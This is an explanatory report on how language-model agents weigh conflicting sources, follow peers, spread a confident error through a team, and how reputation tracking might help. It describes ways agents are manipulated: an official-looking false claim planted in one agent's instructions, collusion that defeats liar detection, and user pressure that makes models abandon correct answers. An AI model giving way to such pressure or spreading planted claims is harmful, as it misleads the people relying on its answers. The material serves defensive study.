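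Suppose A, B and C in the lease case are copies of one model with the same prompt and files. Using the estimates with a uniform prior, their three yeses together multiply the odds of a free exit by about 1.4, the same as a single yes. If the company replaces them with equally accurate models from three families, with a latent correlation of 0.6, the multiplier rises to about 1.8. It would be 3.0 if the agents were fully independent. D's no divides the odds by 6.3.

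## How language-model agents use the cues

D's good record helps the coordinator only if it affects the coordinator's answer. Language models differ widely in how much a source's record affects their answers, even when they can all identify which source has the better record.

### Knowing the better record and acting on it

In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 short scenarios in which sources disagree about a fact, such as where an item is. In one test with two sources, trusted checks have confirmed seven of one source's eight earlier reports but only four of the other's. They asked each model which source had the better record and, in a separate conversation, which claim the model supported. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else.

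The swap effect is the change, in percentage points, in how often a model supports a given claim. A model that ignores records scores 0, and one that always follows the better record scores 100. Zhang and colleagues don't treat either choice as correct, but by Bayes' rule the source with the better record is more likely to be right. With a uniform prior, the two records give estimated reliabilities of 80% and 50%, so the odds are 4 to 1 in that source's favour. To be right as often as possible, a model should side with that source every time, which would score 100. Even a model that picked each claim in proportion to its probability would score 60.

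The table shows results from the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last column gives the effect of the order of the reports in the text, and a positive number means the model favoured the later report.

| Model | Named the better source | Effect of swapping records | Pull of the later report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
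| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | −5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | −1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |

All seven models could identify the better record, but only GPT-6 Sol always acted on that judgment. Qwen3.5-27B was influenced far more by the order of the reports, which carries no information, than by the sources' records. Some children similarly recognise the better informant but don't endorse that informant's answer.

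Some of the variation may come from how the models were run, since the Qwen models answered without reasoning first and the last five in the table used their providers' own settings. A model that can rank sources can still get their records wrong. When the two sources had equal records, Qwen3.5-27B never recognised this. In a follow-up test with unequal records, it recovered both exact counts only 54.5% of the time. A coordinator needs those counts to calculate weights, so it should read them from a stored table, not from the model's memory of the text.

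Rewording the prompt helped some models. Zhang and colleagues restated the relevant facts at the end of the scenario, including each source's record, which raised Qwen3.5-27B's swap effect from 1.0 to 25.6. Arranging the same facts by source made no clear difference, but adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised the effect to 64.4. Qwen3.6-27B improved similarly, from 4.6 to 65.0. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B stayed below 1 throughout. Instructions to be critical had made models distrust good and bad statistics alike, but this rule applied to records stated in the prompt, so the models didn't have to find flaws themselves.

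Models also respond well to a partner's record when the prompt states how the partner behaves and what each action costs. Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed in the partner's past results or in the rules governing them. The best decision differed between the two histories in 31 pairs and was the same in five. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash correctly changed or kept their decision in every pair, but they chose the best action in both histories in only 86% to 97% of pairs. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action in both histories in all 36.

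The same models were worse at deciding when to seek more evidence. In 32 scenarios where testing a partner cost more than it was worth, Sonnet 5 bought a test 29 times and Gemini 26 times. Across all seven models, 61 of the 108 unnecessary tests would have been useless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision.

### Working out a record from unmarked answers

A coordinator often sees only other agents' past answers, not whether they were correct. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could use such a history. The researchers showed a model five earlier questions with two peers' answers to each, then a new question with both peers' answers. One peer was always right and the other always wrong. The researchers trained two small models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, on this task by rewarding correct final answers.

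Two further tests changed the peers' behaviour without retraining the models. In the "flip" test, the peer that had been right in the history was wrong on the new question, and the other was right. A model that relied on the history should do much worse. In the "all wrong" test, both peers were wrong on the new question. The table shows the percentage of right answers and the score of the same kind of model trained without peers.

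| Task and model | What peers showed | Usual | Flip | All wrong | No peers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Qwen | Reasoning | 86.5 | 81.1 | 48.7 | 64.9 |
| Maths, Llama | Reasoning | 86.5 | 83.8 | 32.4 | 37.8 |
| Code, Qwen | Reasoning | 86.5 | 89.2 | 32.4 | 63.5 |
| Code, Llama | Reasoning | 83.8 | 85.1 | 20.3 | 43.2 |
| Maths, Qwen | Answers only | 73.0 | 62.2 | 5.4 | 64.9 |
| Maths, Llama | Answers only | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.5 | 37.8 |
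| Code, Qwen | Answers only | 75.7 | 67.6 | 12.2 | 63.5 |
| Code, Llama | Answers only | 59.5 | 51.4 | 5.4 | 43.2 |

When the peers showed their reasoning, the flip barely changed accuracy, so the models were judging the new solutions and ignoring the history. Judging content is reasonable when there is a solution to read, but using the history would have helped. In the usual condition, a model could have scored 100% by working out which peer had been right and copying it. When the peers gave only answers, the flip lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points in three of the four cases, which suggests the models relied a little on the history. The maths scores are all consistent with a test of just 37 questions, where two questions are worth 5.4 points, so the smaller differences mean little.

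The all-wrong test lowered accuracy by 30 to 68 points, leaving every model less accurate than one with no peers. Zhou and colleagues describe this as conformity, but their training may have caused much of it. In every training example, one peer was right, so a model could earn its reward by always picking one of the two answers its peers gave. In the all-wrong test, that habit always produces a wrong answer.

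Larger models can often work out which peers are reliable. In a harder version, one of four peers was always right and the other three gave answers with deliberate errors. GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 identified the most reliable peer at least 93% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, and 85% to 93% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Of two small models trained for the task, Qwen3-4B scored 97% to 99% on MMLU-Pro and Qwen3-8B scored 82% to 87%. Both fell to between 40% and 53% on GPQA, where guessing would score 25%. The history didn't show which answers were right, so a model that can't answer the questions itself has trouble judging its peers.

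Some models follow a reliable peer too closely. Zhou and colleagues had models summarise the history before they saw the new question, which made the summary hard to ignore. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash was right 85.6% of the time alone and 96.7% with the summary and the peers' answers. When the reliable peer suddenly gave a wrong answer, Gemini's accuracy fell to 46.7%. If these figures hold in general, relying on the summary improves accuracy only if such reversals affect fewer than about 22% of questions. GPT-5-mini gained less from a reliable peer, rising from 80.0% alone to 85.6%, but its 81.1% after the reversal was still slightly above its score alone.

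Choosing better peers to consult doesn't guarantee better answers either. In *Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult Without a Detected Gain*, Chu, Joseph and colleagues (2026) gave six agents one passage each. Two passages held the evidence for a question and four were distractors. Over three rounds, a selection algorithm chose which agent's answer each agent would read before revising its own. The algorithm learned from the quality of the revised answers, and the researchers tested whether keeping what it had learned from 40 earlier questions helped.

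With saved memory, agents chose to go to another agent that had evidence more often, by 4.9 percentage points with Qwen3-32B and 4.1 with Gemma-4-31B. Scores for final answers, based on overlap with the correct wording, changed by −1.3 points (95% interval −3.2 to 0.6) with Qwen3-32B and 0.2 points (−0.6 to 1.0) with Gemma-4-31B.

The change in consultation was too small to expect much more, since it gave each agent about one extra useful consultation every seven or eight questions. There was also little to gain from choosing peers better, because choosing them at random lowered Qwen's score by only about three points compared with starting the algorithm without memory. The agents also exchanged answers without the passages behind them. The evidence was split between two agents, so even a well-chosen peer might have only half of what a reader needed.

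### Giving way to peers

KAIROS, the benchmark in which Song and colleagues defined trust as past agreement with the model's own answers, measures how models react when peers contradict them. It first asks a model each question alone. It then shows the model a history of quiz rounds and a new round in which the peers do one of three things:

- They repeat the model's answer.
- They give the wrong answer that the model finds most plausible, apart from its own.
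- They give the least plausible wrong answer if the model was right, or the correct answer if it was wrong.

The five models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones kept their right answers more often. Qwen2.5 kept 67% of them at 3 billion parameters and 74% at 14 billion, while Llama kept 64% at 3 billion and 68% at 8 billion.

Past agreement made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen much easier to mislead and slightly easier to correct. When the peers gave the least plausible wrong answer, it kept 73.6% of its right answers if they had never agreed with it before and 51.2% if they always had. When the peers gave the correct answer, it corrected 67.1% of its errors if they had never agreed with it before and 72.5% if they always had.

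Song and colleagues also found that, with peers, models switched from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Models trained with their best method averaged 65.6% accuracy alone and 60.7% with peers. But peers in the KAIROS benchmark play their three roles equally often, so on questions with several options they are right only about a third of the time, whatever their history with the model. A model that is right more often than that would do best to ignore them. KAIROS therefore shows that models give weight to useless peers, but it can't show whether they would learn to follow good ones.

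A model that never changes its mind would keep all its right answers but never accept a correction. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, separate these two effects with a measure from signal detection theory, which studies how well people or machines tell a signal from noise. If a model accepts a share *H* of correct challenges and a share *F* of incorrect ones, its discrimination is

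$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. A model that accepts both kinds of challenge equally often scores 0, however stubborn or compliant it is. Treating every abandoned right answer as an accepted challenge, the Qwen figures above give a *d′* of 1.07 with peers that had never agreed with the model and 0.63 with peers that always had.

Basta and colleagues applied the measure to seven models under pressure from simulated users, so their results may not carry over to pressure from other agents. Only the two GPT-6 models discriminated well. When users cited a source that the model couldn't look up, five of the seven models gave way more readily and four discriminated less well. Stronger wording added little. Telling models to change an answer only on verifiable evidence mostly changed how readily they gave way, and improved discrimination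 in only one model.

How easily a model gave way in a quiz didn't predict whether it would break a rule when carrying out a task. In a customer-support task, models were allowed to change an account only after a system message had confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven models never broke this rule, including some that readily abandoned correct quiz answers. They could check for the system message, whereas a bare assertion about a quiz question gave them nothing definite to check. A coordinator that gives way too easily in discussion may therefore still follow a firm rule, such as not giving notice on a lease until a lawyer has signed off.

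### Counting separate sources

Models discount repeated evidence better than their response to peers might suggest. Zhang and colleagues first repeated one report in a set, then had a second speaker pass on the same original record, and finally gave that speaker a separate record. Only the last step adds evidence. The table shows how many percentage points each step moved models' choices.

| Model | Same report repeated | Second speaker, same record | Second speaker, separate record |
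|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 75.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.0 | 5.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | −23.0 | −1.3 | 42.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | −2.7 | 6.7 | 35.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.3 | 9.7 | 27.0 |

All five models responded most to a separate record. Hearing the same report twice should change nothing, but Opus 4.7 gave too much weight to repetition, and GPT-6 Sol moved 23 points in the other direction.

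The closest human comparison is the coloured-ball task, in which adults also discounted shared evidence. The news-article experiments are less comparable because a journalist might have vetted the expert, whereas the speakers in Zhang's scenarios only pass on records.

How a model uses one cue is a poor predictor of how it uses another. GPT-5.4 was the most sensitive of the five models to separate evidence but almost ignored track records. GPT-6 Sol followed track records perfectly. In another test that varied several cues at once, making the evidence independent changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by only 0.7 points, probably because the track records had already determined most of them. A company that wants its coordinator to use both cues has to test for both.

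### Numbers that only look rigorous

A report can also gain influence from the evidence it appears to contain. In Pradhan and Goley's workplace threads, where one of four sources dissents, describing a sound method greatly increased the dissenter's influence, and adding valid statistics increased it further. Adding impossible statistics increased it about 74% as much as adding valid ones. Technical jargon that didn't suit the problem had almost no effect.

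Pradhan and Goley conclude that models can detect fabricated numbers but don't use this ability when they combine sources. Their results by subject only partly support this. The table shows how often Claude Opus 4.5 identified the flaw when it reviewed the claim alone, and the dissenter's share of the four sources' total influence on the model's estimate. If all four sources had equal influence, the dissenter's share would be 25%.

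| Subject | Found the flaw alone | Method only | With valid statistics | With impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Disease prevalence | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |
| Advertising returns | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |

On customer retention, the impossible numbers added nothing to the source's influence, so Opus did discount them, but it should also have trusted the source less for reporting them. On advertising, Opus mostly couldn't recognise the flaw even when it reviewed the claim in isolation, so it wasn't failing to use an ability it had. Disease prevalence clearly shows the failure that Pradhan and Goley describe, because Opus could nearly always identify the flaw, yet the fabricated figure still raised the source's influence by 10 points.

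They also looked for the check inside two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. When these models read a claim on its own, a simple classifier trained on their internal activity for claims in one subject could usually tell valid statistics from impossible ones in another. When they read the same claim among four sources, the classifier did little better than chance. The models may therefore not carry out the check when they combine sources, which would explain why asking them to think critically had so little effect. A coordinator could avoid this problem by using a separate model call to review each report's evidence before comparing the reports.

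Appearing rigorous helps a source most when no other source agrees with it, and much less when others do. D is the only agent that says no, so it would gain the most influence from a well-presented argument, whether or not its evidence was sound.

### A liar among four scouts

In the tests so far, the model received all the evidence in one prompt. In Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, Claude models had to learn about their sources over ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take. Each model acted as a listener that couldn't observe the world it was deciding about. Four scripted scouts each reported on part of that world, and one of them lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the listener that a scout might be unreliable, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report.

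Anthropic compared the models with a simple rule that averages all the reports and another that drops a scout once contradictions with two others identify it as the liar. As lies became more frequent, the Sonnet models' routing accuracy fell to about 62%, while the newer Mythos 5's stayed near 85%. Newer models generally did better, and the models ranked in the same order across scenarios.

The evidence against the liar builds up quickly. A scout that lies in 20% of its reports has an 89% chance of telling at least one lie in ten reports. But to use that evidence, the listener has to notice the contradiction, work out which scout caused it and remember the result in later decisions. The accuracy figures don't show which of these steps the weaker models failed at. Asking the listener after each decision which scouts it trusted would help to identify the failed step.

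One published criticism is that the design is too easy. Real systems often have far more than four sources, and several might tell the same false story. Even two colluding scouts would defeat the rule that drops liars, because the four scouts would split two against two. A better test would use perhaps 30 to 50 sources and gradually increase the share that collude until listeners start to believe the false story.

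### One agent with the decisive fact

In Anthropic's other test, a group does better if it listens to an agent that is alone in what it says. The test is a "hidden profile" task, in which a group chooses between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all the agents know favour the worse option, but individual agents know other facts that together favour the better one.

Suppose four agents are choosing between candidates X and Y. They all know the same three facts in favour of X, and each also knows a different fact in favour of Y that the others don't. Every fact doubles the odds of the candidate it supports. Each agent starts with three facts for X and one for Y, which gives odds of 4 to 1 for X. If they pool their facts, they have four for Y and three for X, and the odds become 2 to 1 for Y. The group will correctly favour Y only if its members mention what they alone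 know and the others take it seriously.

Anthropic ran 400 discussions with each model, in groups of four copies. A majority chose the better option in about 85% of discussions among copies of Mythos 5, but in only 17% to 36% of those among copies of the other models. A majority of four needs at least three votes, so agents voting at random would have picked the better option 31% of the time. Most of the groups therefore gained little or nothing from talking. The models could judge the evidence when it was all in one place, since a single agent with all the facts was right nearly 100% of the time.

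Anthropic compares this with research on people, whose discussions also tend to settle on what everybody already knows. But it didn't give people the same task, so the result doesn't show whether these groups did better or worse than people would. The final votes also don't show whether agents kept their private facts to themselves or shared them and were ignored. Only the second failure is about whom to believe. Recording how many private facts came up in each discussion, and whether any votes changed afterwards, would show how common each failure was.

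As Anthropic points out, no single level of trust suits both tests. The listener should often discount a scout's report that conflicts with the others, but in the hidden-profile task it should give weight to one agent's evidence against a view that the others share.

A listener can do well on both tests by comparing the facts that agents report instead of their conclusions. The lying scout contradicts what other scouts say about the same route. An agent with a decisive private fact disagrees only with the conclusion that the others drew without it, not with the facts they reported. Mythos 5 had the best results on both tests, so a model doesn't have to give up one skill to gain the other. In the lease case, if D quotes clause 12 differently from A, B and C, the coordinator has some reason to doubt D and can read the clause to find out who is right. If D instead cites an amendment that the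 others never mention, their agreement is hardly any evidence against it, and the coordinator should ask whether they have read it.

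## How one confident error spreads

If A and B read C's answer before giving their own, the coordinator may hear three agents agree when only C has looked at the lease, and C may be wrong. In a cascade, a series of agents each adopt the previous answer, so the later answers look like agreement but add no evidence.

### From one claim to apparent agreement

An error can spread without any agent repeating it word for word. In the lease case, it might happen like this:

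1. C reports that it is 99% sure the lease allows a free exit.
2. A, which is planning the move, takes this as a premise and budgets nothing for a penalty.
3. B summarises A's plan and writes that the company can leave at no cost.
4. B saves the summary in the team's shared memory, which doesn't record that the claim came from C.
5. The coordinator asks about the lease. A and B find the summary and say yes, C says yes again, and the coordinator counts three agents in favour.

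Step 2 is the hardest to notice because A's budget never mentions the lease. A search for C's sentence would miss the budget, and correcting C's report would leave the budget wrong. *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim or depends on it.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that even perfectly rational people can start a cascade. In their model, people choose between two options one after another. Each person has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not why.

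Suppose agents answer a yes-or-no question in turn, and each agent's private evidence points to the right answer 70% of the time. The first agent follows its own evidence. The second gives the same answer if its evidence agrees. If its evidence disagrees, its information is evenly balanced and it tosses a coin. The two agents agree on the right answer 59.5% of the time and on the wrong answer 19.5% of the time. In the other 21% of cases they disagree, so their answers cancel out and the third agent follows its own evidence, as the first did.

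If the first two agents both say yes, the first answer multiplies the odds of yes by 2.33, and the second by only 1.31 because that agent may have tossed a coin. The odds are then 3.05 to 1. If the third agent's own evidence favours no, that divides the odds by 2.33, which still leaves 1.31 to 1 in favour of yes. The third agent therefore says yes whatever its evidence. Its answer gives the fourth agent no new information, so the fourth agent and every later one are in the same position.

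The chain settles on the wrong answer with probability

$$\frac{0.195}{0.595+0.195} = 0.247,$$

or about 25% of the time. Eleven agents that voted without seeing each other's answers would be wrong only about 8% of the time.

The chain's agreement justifies odds of only 3.05 to 1, however long the chain gets. Rational agents know this, so their cascades are fragile. If an outside source that is right 80% of the time says no, the odds fall below even and the next agent goes back to using its own evidence. But an agent that treats eleven copied yeses as independent puts the odds at about 11,000 to 1, so one good source won't change its mind.

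### A first speaker who is too sure

Now suppose the first agent is right only 60% of the time but says it is 95% sure, and the others believe it. When it says yes, they put the odds of yes at 19 to 1. A second agent whose own evidence says no divides those odds by 2.33, which leaves about 8 to 1 in favour of yes, so it also says yes. Every later agent does the same. The chain is right 60% of the time, less often than any of the followers would be alone.

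A follower whose evidence contradicts the first agent's claim still ends up 89% sure of it, and one whose evidence supports it ends up 98% sure, so a coordinator that checked the group's confidence would see no sign of trouble. The first agent doesn't need to be this convincing. The followers stop using their own evidence once they believe it is more than 70% reliable.

The agents may already have the evidence they need to correct the error. Pooling four opposing observations would divide the odds in favor of the claim by about 30, enough to overturn it even at 19 to 1. With ten followers, pooling everyone's evidence would make the group right 85% of the time, even if it still started with 95% confidence in the first agent's claim.

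### Following a false claim through a team

Xie and colleagues model the spread of a false claim much as epidemiologists model a disease. Let $s_i(t)$ be the probability that agent *i* has adopted the claim by round *t*. Then

$$s_i(t+1) = (1-\delta)\,s_i(t) + \bigl(1-s_i(t)\bigr)\Bigl[1-\prod_{j}\bigl(1-\beta s_j(t)\bigr)\Bigr],$$

where the product covers every agent *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. β is the chance that reading one agent that holds the claim leads to adoption, and δ is the chance of dropping the claim again. In this model, repetition persuades even when it adds no evidence. If β is 0.37, an agent that reads one believer adopts the claim 37% of the time, and an agent that reads three adopts it 75% of the time.

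A small error grows at first if βρ > δ, where β is the chance that an agent adopts the error when exposed to it, δ is the rate at which agents drop it, and ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how much it feeds messages back into itself. If *n* agents all read each other, ρ is *n* − 1. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to real runs, β ranged from 0.37 to 0.92, but δ was never above 0.025. Even with δ at 0.025, an error among four agents that all read each other would die out only if fewer than 1% of exposures led to adoption. The condition can't predict whether an error will spread through a strictly one-way chain, where ρ is zero but an error can still pass from the first agent to the last.

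Researchers tested how an error spreads by writing an outdated notice about a change of data source into the first agent's instructions in six popular frameworks for building multi-agent systems. In five of the six, every agent eventually adopted the notice, even in some teams that included a reviewer.

That test shows how well a claim spreads once one agent has accepted it, but not how easily agents accept claims, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions. A plain false claim in an ordinary message rarely affected the final output. The main exception was one framework on logic and calculation tasks, where it affected the output 47% of the time. When the researchers made the claim look official, it succeeded in at least 77% of runs in five of the six frameworks.

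Xie and colleagues also argue that errors become harder to reverse over time. They found that intervening at step 2 left 1.0 rounds of polluted text, compared with 3.9 at step 6. But this measure includes text produced before the intervention, so it would rise even if late corrections worked as well as early ones.

One countermeasure splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed claims. It passes claims that follow from the record and sends claims that contradict it back to the sender. It checks the rest or labels them as unverified. Depending on how much it checked, it kept the false claim out of the final output in 89% to 94% of runs on average, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages. In one framework, LangGraph, the figure fell to 58% to 77% in the worst settings.

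Detecting errors without blocking them kept only 3% of runs clean, about the same as having no protection. A rival method that judged whole messages kept 79% of runs clean but produced a usable result in only 11% of runs, because it often stopped the work along with the error.

### Debate compared with a vote

Multi-agent debate should help agents catch each other's mistakes, because each agent reads the others' answers before revising its own. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle et al., 2026) tested this by giving a false passage to some agents in a group of three and having the group debate. It compared the result with a vote among three copies of the agents that had read the same passages but never communicated.

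When one of the three agents had read the false passage, debate was never significantly better than the vote, and on moral questions it was 7 to 12 percentage points worse. A vote already overrules a single misinformed agent, so debate can only give that agent a chance to persuade the others. When two or all three agents had read the passage, debate was up to 24 points better, though one of the three models improved only in some cases. The agents presumably recovered by using their own knowledge, which they could not do with a lease they had never read.

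Misinformed agents disagreed with their peers much more often than other agents did, so they had more chances to convert someone. Agents that disagreed with them switched to their answer no more often than to any other dissenter's. When the misinformed agent spoke last, 24% to 62% of the agents that disagreed with it adopted its answer, compared with at most 17% when it spoke first. Some of this gap may come from how switching was measured, because agents that speak later may have been persuaded before they first answer.

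A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised accuracy by up to 18 points when all three agents had read the false passage, and didn't significantly lower it when the passage was true. The warning worked better than the vague requests to think critically that Pradhan and Goley tested, perhaps because it specified which information to doubt. Adding a verifier agent before the vote didn't help. Becker and colleagues suggest that it spoke too late, after the other agents had stated their solutions.

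*M3MAD-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 failed debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced each other's mistakes, and in 17, a correct answer came up but the final step did not select it. The 65 cases don't prove that debate caused the failures, because if all the agents were wrong from the start, a vote without debate would have failed too.

Across the same benchmark, the standard form of debate did slightly better than a vote among five samples from one model. On text questions, debate scored 0.5 to 1.3 points higher with four of the five models and 0.2 points lower with the fifth. Extra rounds of debate helped little. Making one agent argue the opposite side, a common remedy for groupthink, usually made results worse. With Llama-3.1-8B, it gave 38.2% accuracy, compared with 51.0% for a single model.

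### When discussion corrects errors

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of what happens inside debates. It covers 7,300 tasks run with different teams, some of which could search for evidence. The table shows the percentage of debates that went from a wrong first majority to a right final answer, and the percentage that went from right to wrong.

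| Questions | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA) | 56.2 | 0.4 |
| Several-step facts (HotpotQA) | 24.9 | 4.8 |
| Several-step facts (MuSiQue) | 16.3 | 1.8 |
| Broad exam (MMLU) | 13.2 | 1.4 |
| Finance (FinQA) | 12.8 | 2.0 |
| Moral judgement (Ethics) | 3.3 | 12.3 |
| All | 20.7 | 3.6 |

Pitre and colleagues stress that wrong majorities stayed wrong about twice as often as they recovered. But in their data, about a tenth of right majorities became wrong, and debates corrected almost six times as many majorities as they corrupted.

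Few of these recoveries came from an agent that had been right at the start. A correct minority changed the group's answer in 5.8% of debates and lost in 13.5%, so it won about 30% of the time. Most groups that recovered seem to have done so through new evidence or further reasoning rather than by recognising which agent to believe.

Access to evidence made the largest difference. On the two sets of multi-step factual questions, letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven had no significant effect.

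Discussion also works better when agents can check each other's arguments. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared debate with a plain vote for ten teams of small models from 2023 and 2024. Debate made all ten teams worse on common-sense questions and seven worse on a broad exam, but it improved six on school maths. The changes ranged from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 5.6. Agents can find and correct the wrong step in a faulty calculation, but often there is no such step to find in a common-sense or moral judgement.

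Across all their debates, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Telling them they would earn a payoff only for correct answers didn't reduce these harmful switches.

Strong models help too. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) found that in debates over logic puzzles, success depended mainly on the models' reasoning ability and diversity. Letting agents see each other's confidence helped little.

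### How a minority can correct a group

A decisive argument can't help an outnumbered agent win a vote that counts only final answers. *The Consensus Trap* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. If a voting rule treats all agents and all answers alike, it can't distinguish three wrong answers against two right ones from three right answers against two wrong ones. A rule that reliably overrules a wrong minority will therefore also overrule a right one. The proof doesn't apply to votes weighted by track record, because they don't treat all agents alike, so D can outweigh A, B and C.

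Liu and colleagues tested another remedy, in which five agents take turns extending a shared chain of reasoning, each adding up to 100 tokens. The system produces five answers this way and chooses among them by vote. To introduce errors, the researchers privately told some agents that a particular wrong answer was correct.

When most of the agents had received the false hint, taking turns raised accuracy by an average of 25.1 percentage points over an ordinary vote, and ordinary debate raised it by 4.0. When only a minority had received the hint, taking turns gained 0.1 points over a vote and debate lost 5.2. On one task, tracking objects as people swapped them, misleading three of five copies of Llama-3.3-70B reduced the vote's accuracy to 0.8%, while taking turns reached 89.1%.

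The method works because the misled agents did little damage in the middle of an argument. In a separate test on algebra questions, Liu and colleagues measured how each contribution changed the log-odds of the right answer against the wrong one. In complete rounds, an agent without the hint raised them by 0.352 on average, and a misled agent lowered them by only 0.047. With two of the first kind and three of the second, a full round therefore raised them by

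$$2 \times 0.352 - 3 \times 0.047 = 0.563.$$

The misled agents mostly continued whatever sound reasoning they found. This may not hold for an agent that has read a false document and can write a plausible argument from it. All the tasks also had checkable steps. Taking turns can also reduce accuracy. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's accuracy fell by 17 points on one set of algebra questions when two of the five agents were misled.

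In the lease case, D would need to quote the amendment while the agents are still working out their answer. If A, B and C then have to continue from that quotation, they can't repeat the summary without addressing the amendment.

### Who reads whom

How far an error spreads also depends on where it starts. In two frameworks with a supervisor that coordinates worker agents, Xie and colleagues found that a false claim starting with the supervisor spread to the whole team every time. When the claim started with a worker, the average infection rate was only 10% in one framework and 16% in the other, because the claim had to get past the supervisor first.

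*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Han, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared network shapes using seven agents that judged 448 claims from a fact-checking site. Each agent combined its own answer with its neighbours', weighted by stated confidence. Its own answer also got a weight of α, and each neighbour's got 1 − α. The best α was usually 0.75.

When all the agents are equally confident, an agent that gives its own answer three times the weight of each neighbour's can still be overruled if it has enough neighbours. With six neighbours, its own answer gets a third of the total weight, and it changes its mind when five of them disagree. With two, its own answer gets 60% of the weight, so they can't overrule it.

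With GPT-4o and α at 0.75, a ring in which each agent read two neighbours reached 79% accuracy after an average of 5.1 rounds, while a network in which every agent read all the others reached 85% after 3.4. GPT-4o alone scored 70%, so some conformity helped. But denser connections also produced more high-confidence errors, which a person reviewing only low-confidence answers would miss.

When one central agent made the decision, the team's accuracy depended on that agent. A GPT-4o centre with GPT-3.5 in one branch of its team was right 82% of the time. A GPT-3.5 centre with the stronger GPT-4o in one branch was right 77% of the time. The GPT-3.5 centre also agreed more often with its GPT-3.5 branch (81%) than with its more accurate GPT-4o branch (69%). It may favour answers that resemble its own, but agents on the same model would also agree more often simply because they make the same mistakes.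 Han and colleagues report standard errors of up to 9 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

### When the most trusted agent is wrong

Weighting agents by reputation gives the most trusted agent some of a supervisor's influence. None of these experiments tested such weights, but arithmetic shows when they limit the damage from errors and when they concentrate it.

Suppose D has a record of being right 90% of the time, and ten other agents each have independent evidence that is right 70% of the time. The table shows how often the group is right if D is still 90% accurate, and how often it is right if an update has cut D's accuracy to 50% without anyone noticing.

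| How the group decides | D is right 90% of the time | D is right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| The ten read D's answer first and follow it | 90% | 50% |
| All answer separately, and votes are weighted by record | 96% | 82% |
| All answer separately, and votes count equally | 94% | 90% |

Weighting votes by each agent's record scores 2 points higher than equal votes when D's record is accurate and 8 points lower when it is out of date. Letting the others read D's answer first does much more harm, because they then stop contributing their own evidence. So reputation weights are fairly safe if the coordinator collects the answers separately, but dangerous if agents can see the most trusted agent's answer. Real agents make many of the same errors, so collecting answers separately would help them less than it does in the table.

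A small team has less protection against D's errors. If D has only two colleagues, each right 60% of the time, a vote weighted by record always follows D, so all of D's errors become the team's errors. Equal votes would correct 36% of those errors but would overrule D too often when it is right. Following D is the better policy unless its true accuracy is below 69%, which would mean its record was badly wrong. But if D misreads one kind of amendment, the company will get every lease with that amendment wrong.

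Only marks from outside the group can reveal this. Scoring agents by how often they match the team's answer wouldn't, because the team's answer is always D's.

It makes sense to focus those checks on the agents that others rely on most. In one version of Xie and colleagues' countermeasure, the system fully checked uncertain claims only when they came from influential agents, such as those that summarise or make the final decision. This kept 93% of runs free of the false claim, compared with 94% when the system checked every uncertain claim, and used about half as many tokens per usable result.

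## Building a reliability tracker for AI agents

The weights for A, B, C and D came from the lawyers' marks. A company that relies on many agents needs software to collect such marks, update each agent's record and calculate how much each report should count. Computer scientists call this a reputation system, and they built several kinds before agents ran on language models.

### Second-hand reports

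A new agent has no record with the coordinator, but other agents may have worked with it. Early reputation systems differed mainly in how they used those agents' reports. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* describes eBay's method, which added up the ratings that buyers and sellers had given each other over six months. The Beta Reputation System instead counted good and bad ratings and turned the counts into a Beta estimate. Both treated every rating as honest. A later version of the Beta system discarded ratings far from the average, which helps only when most raters are honest.

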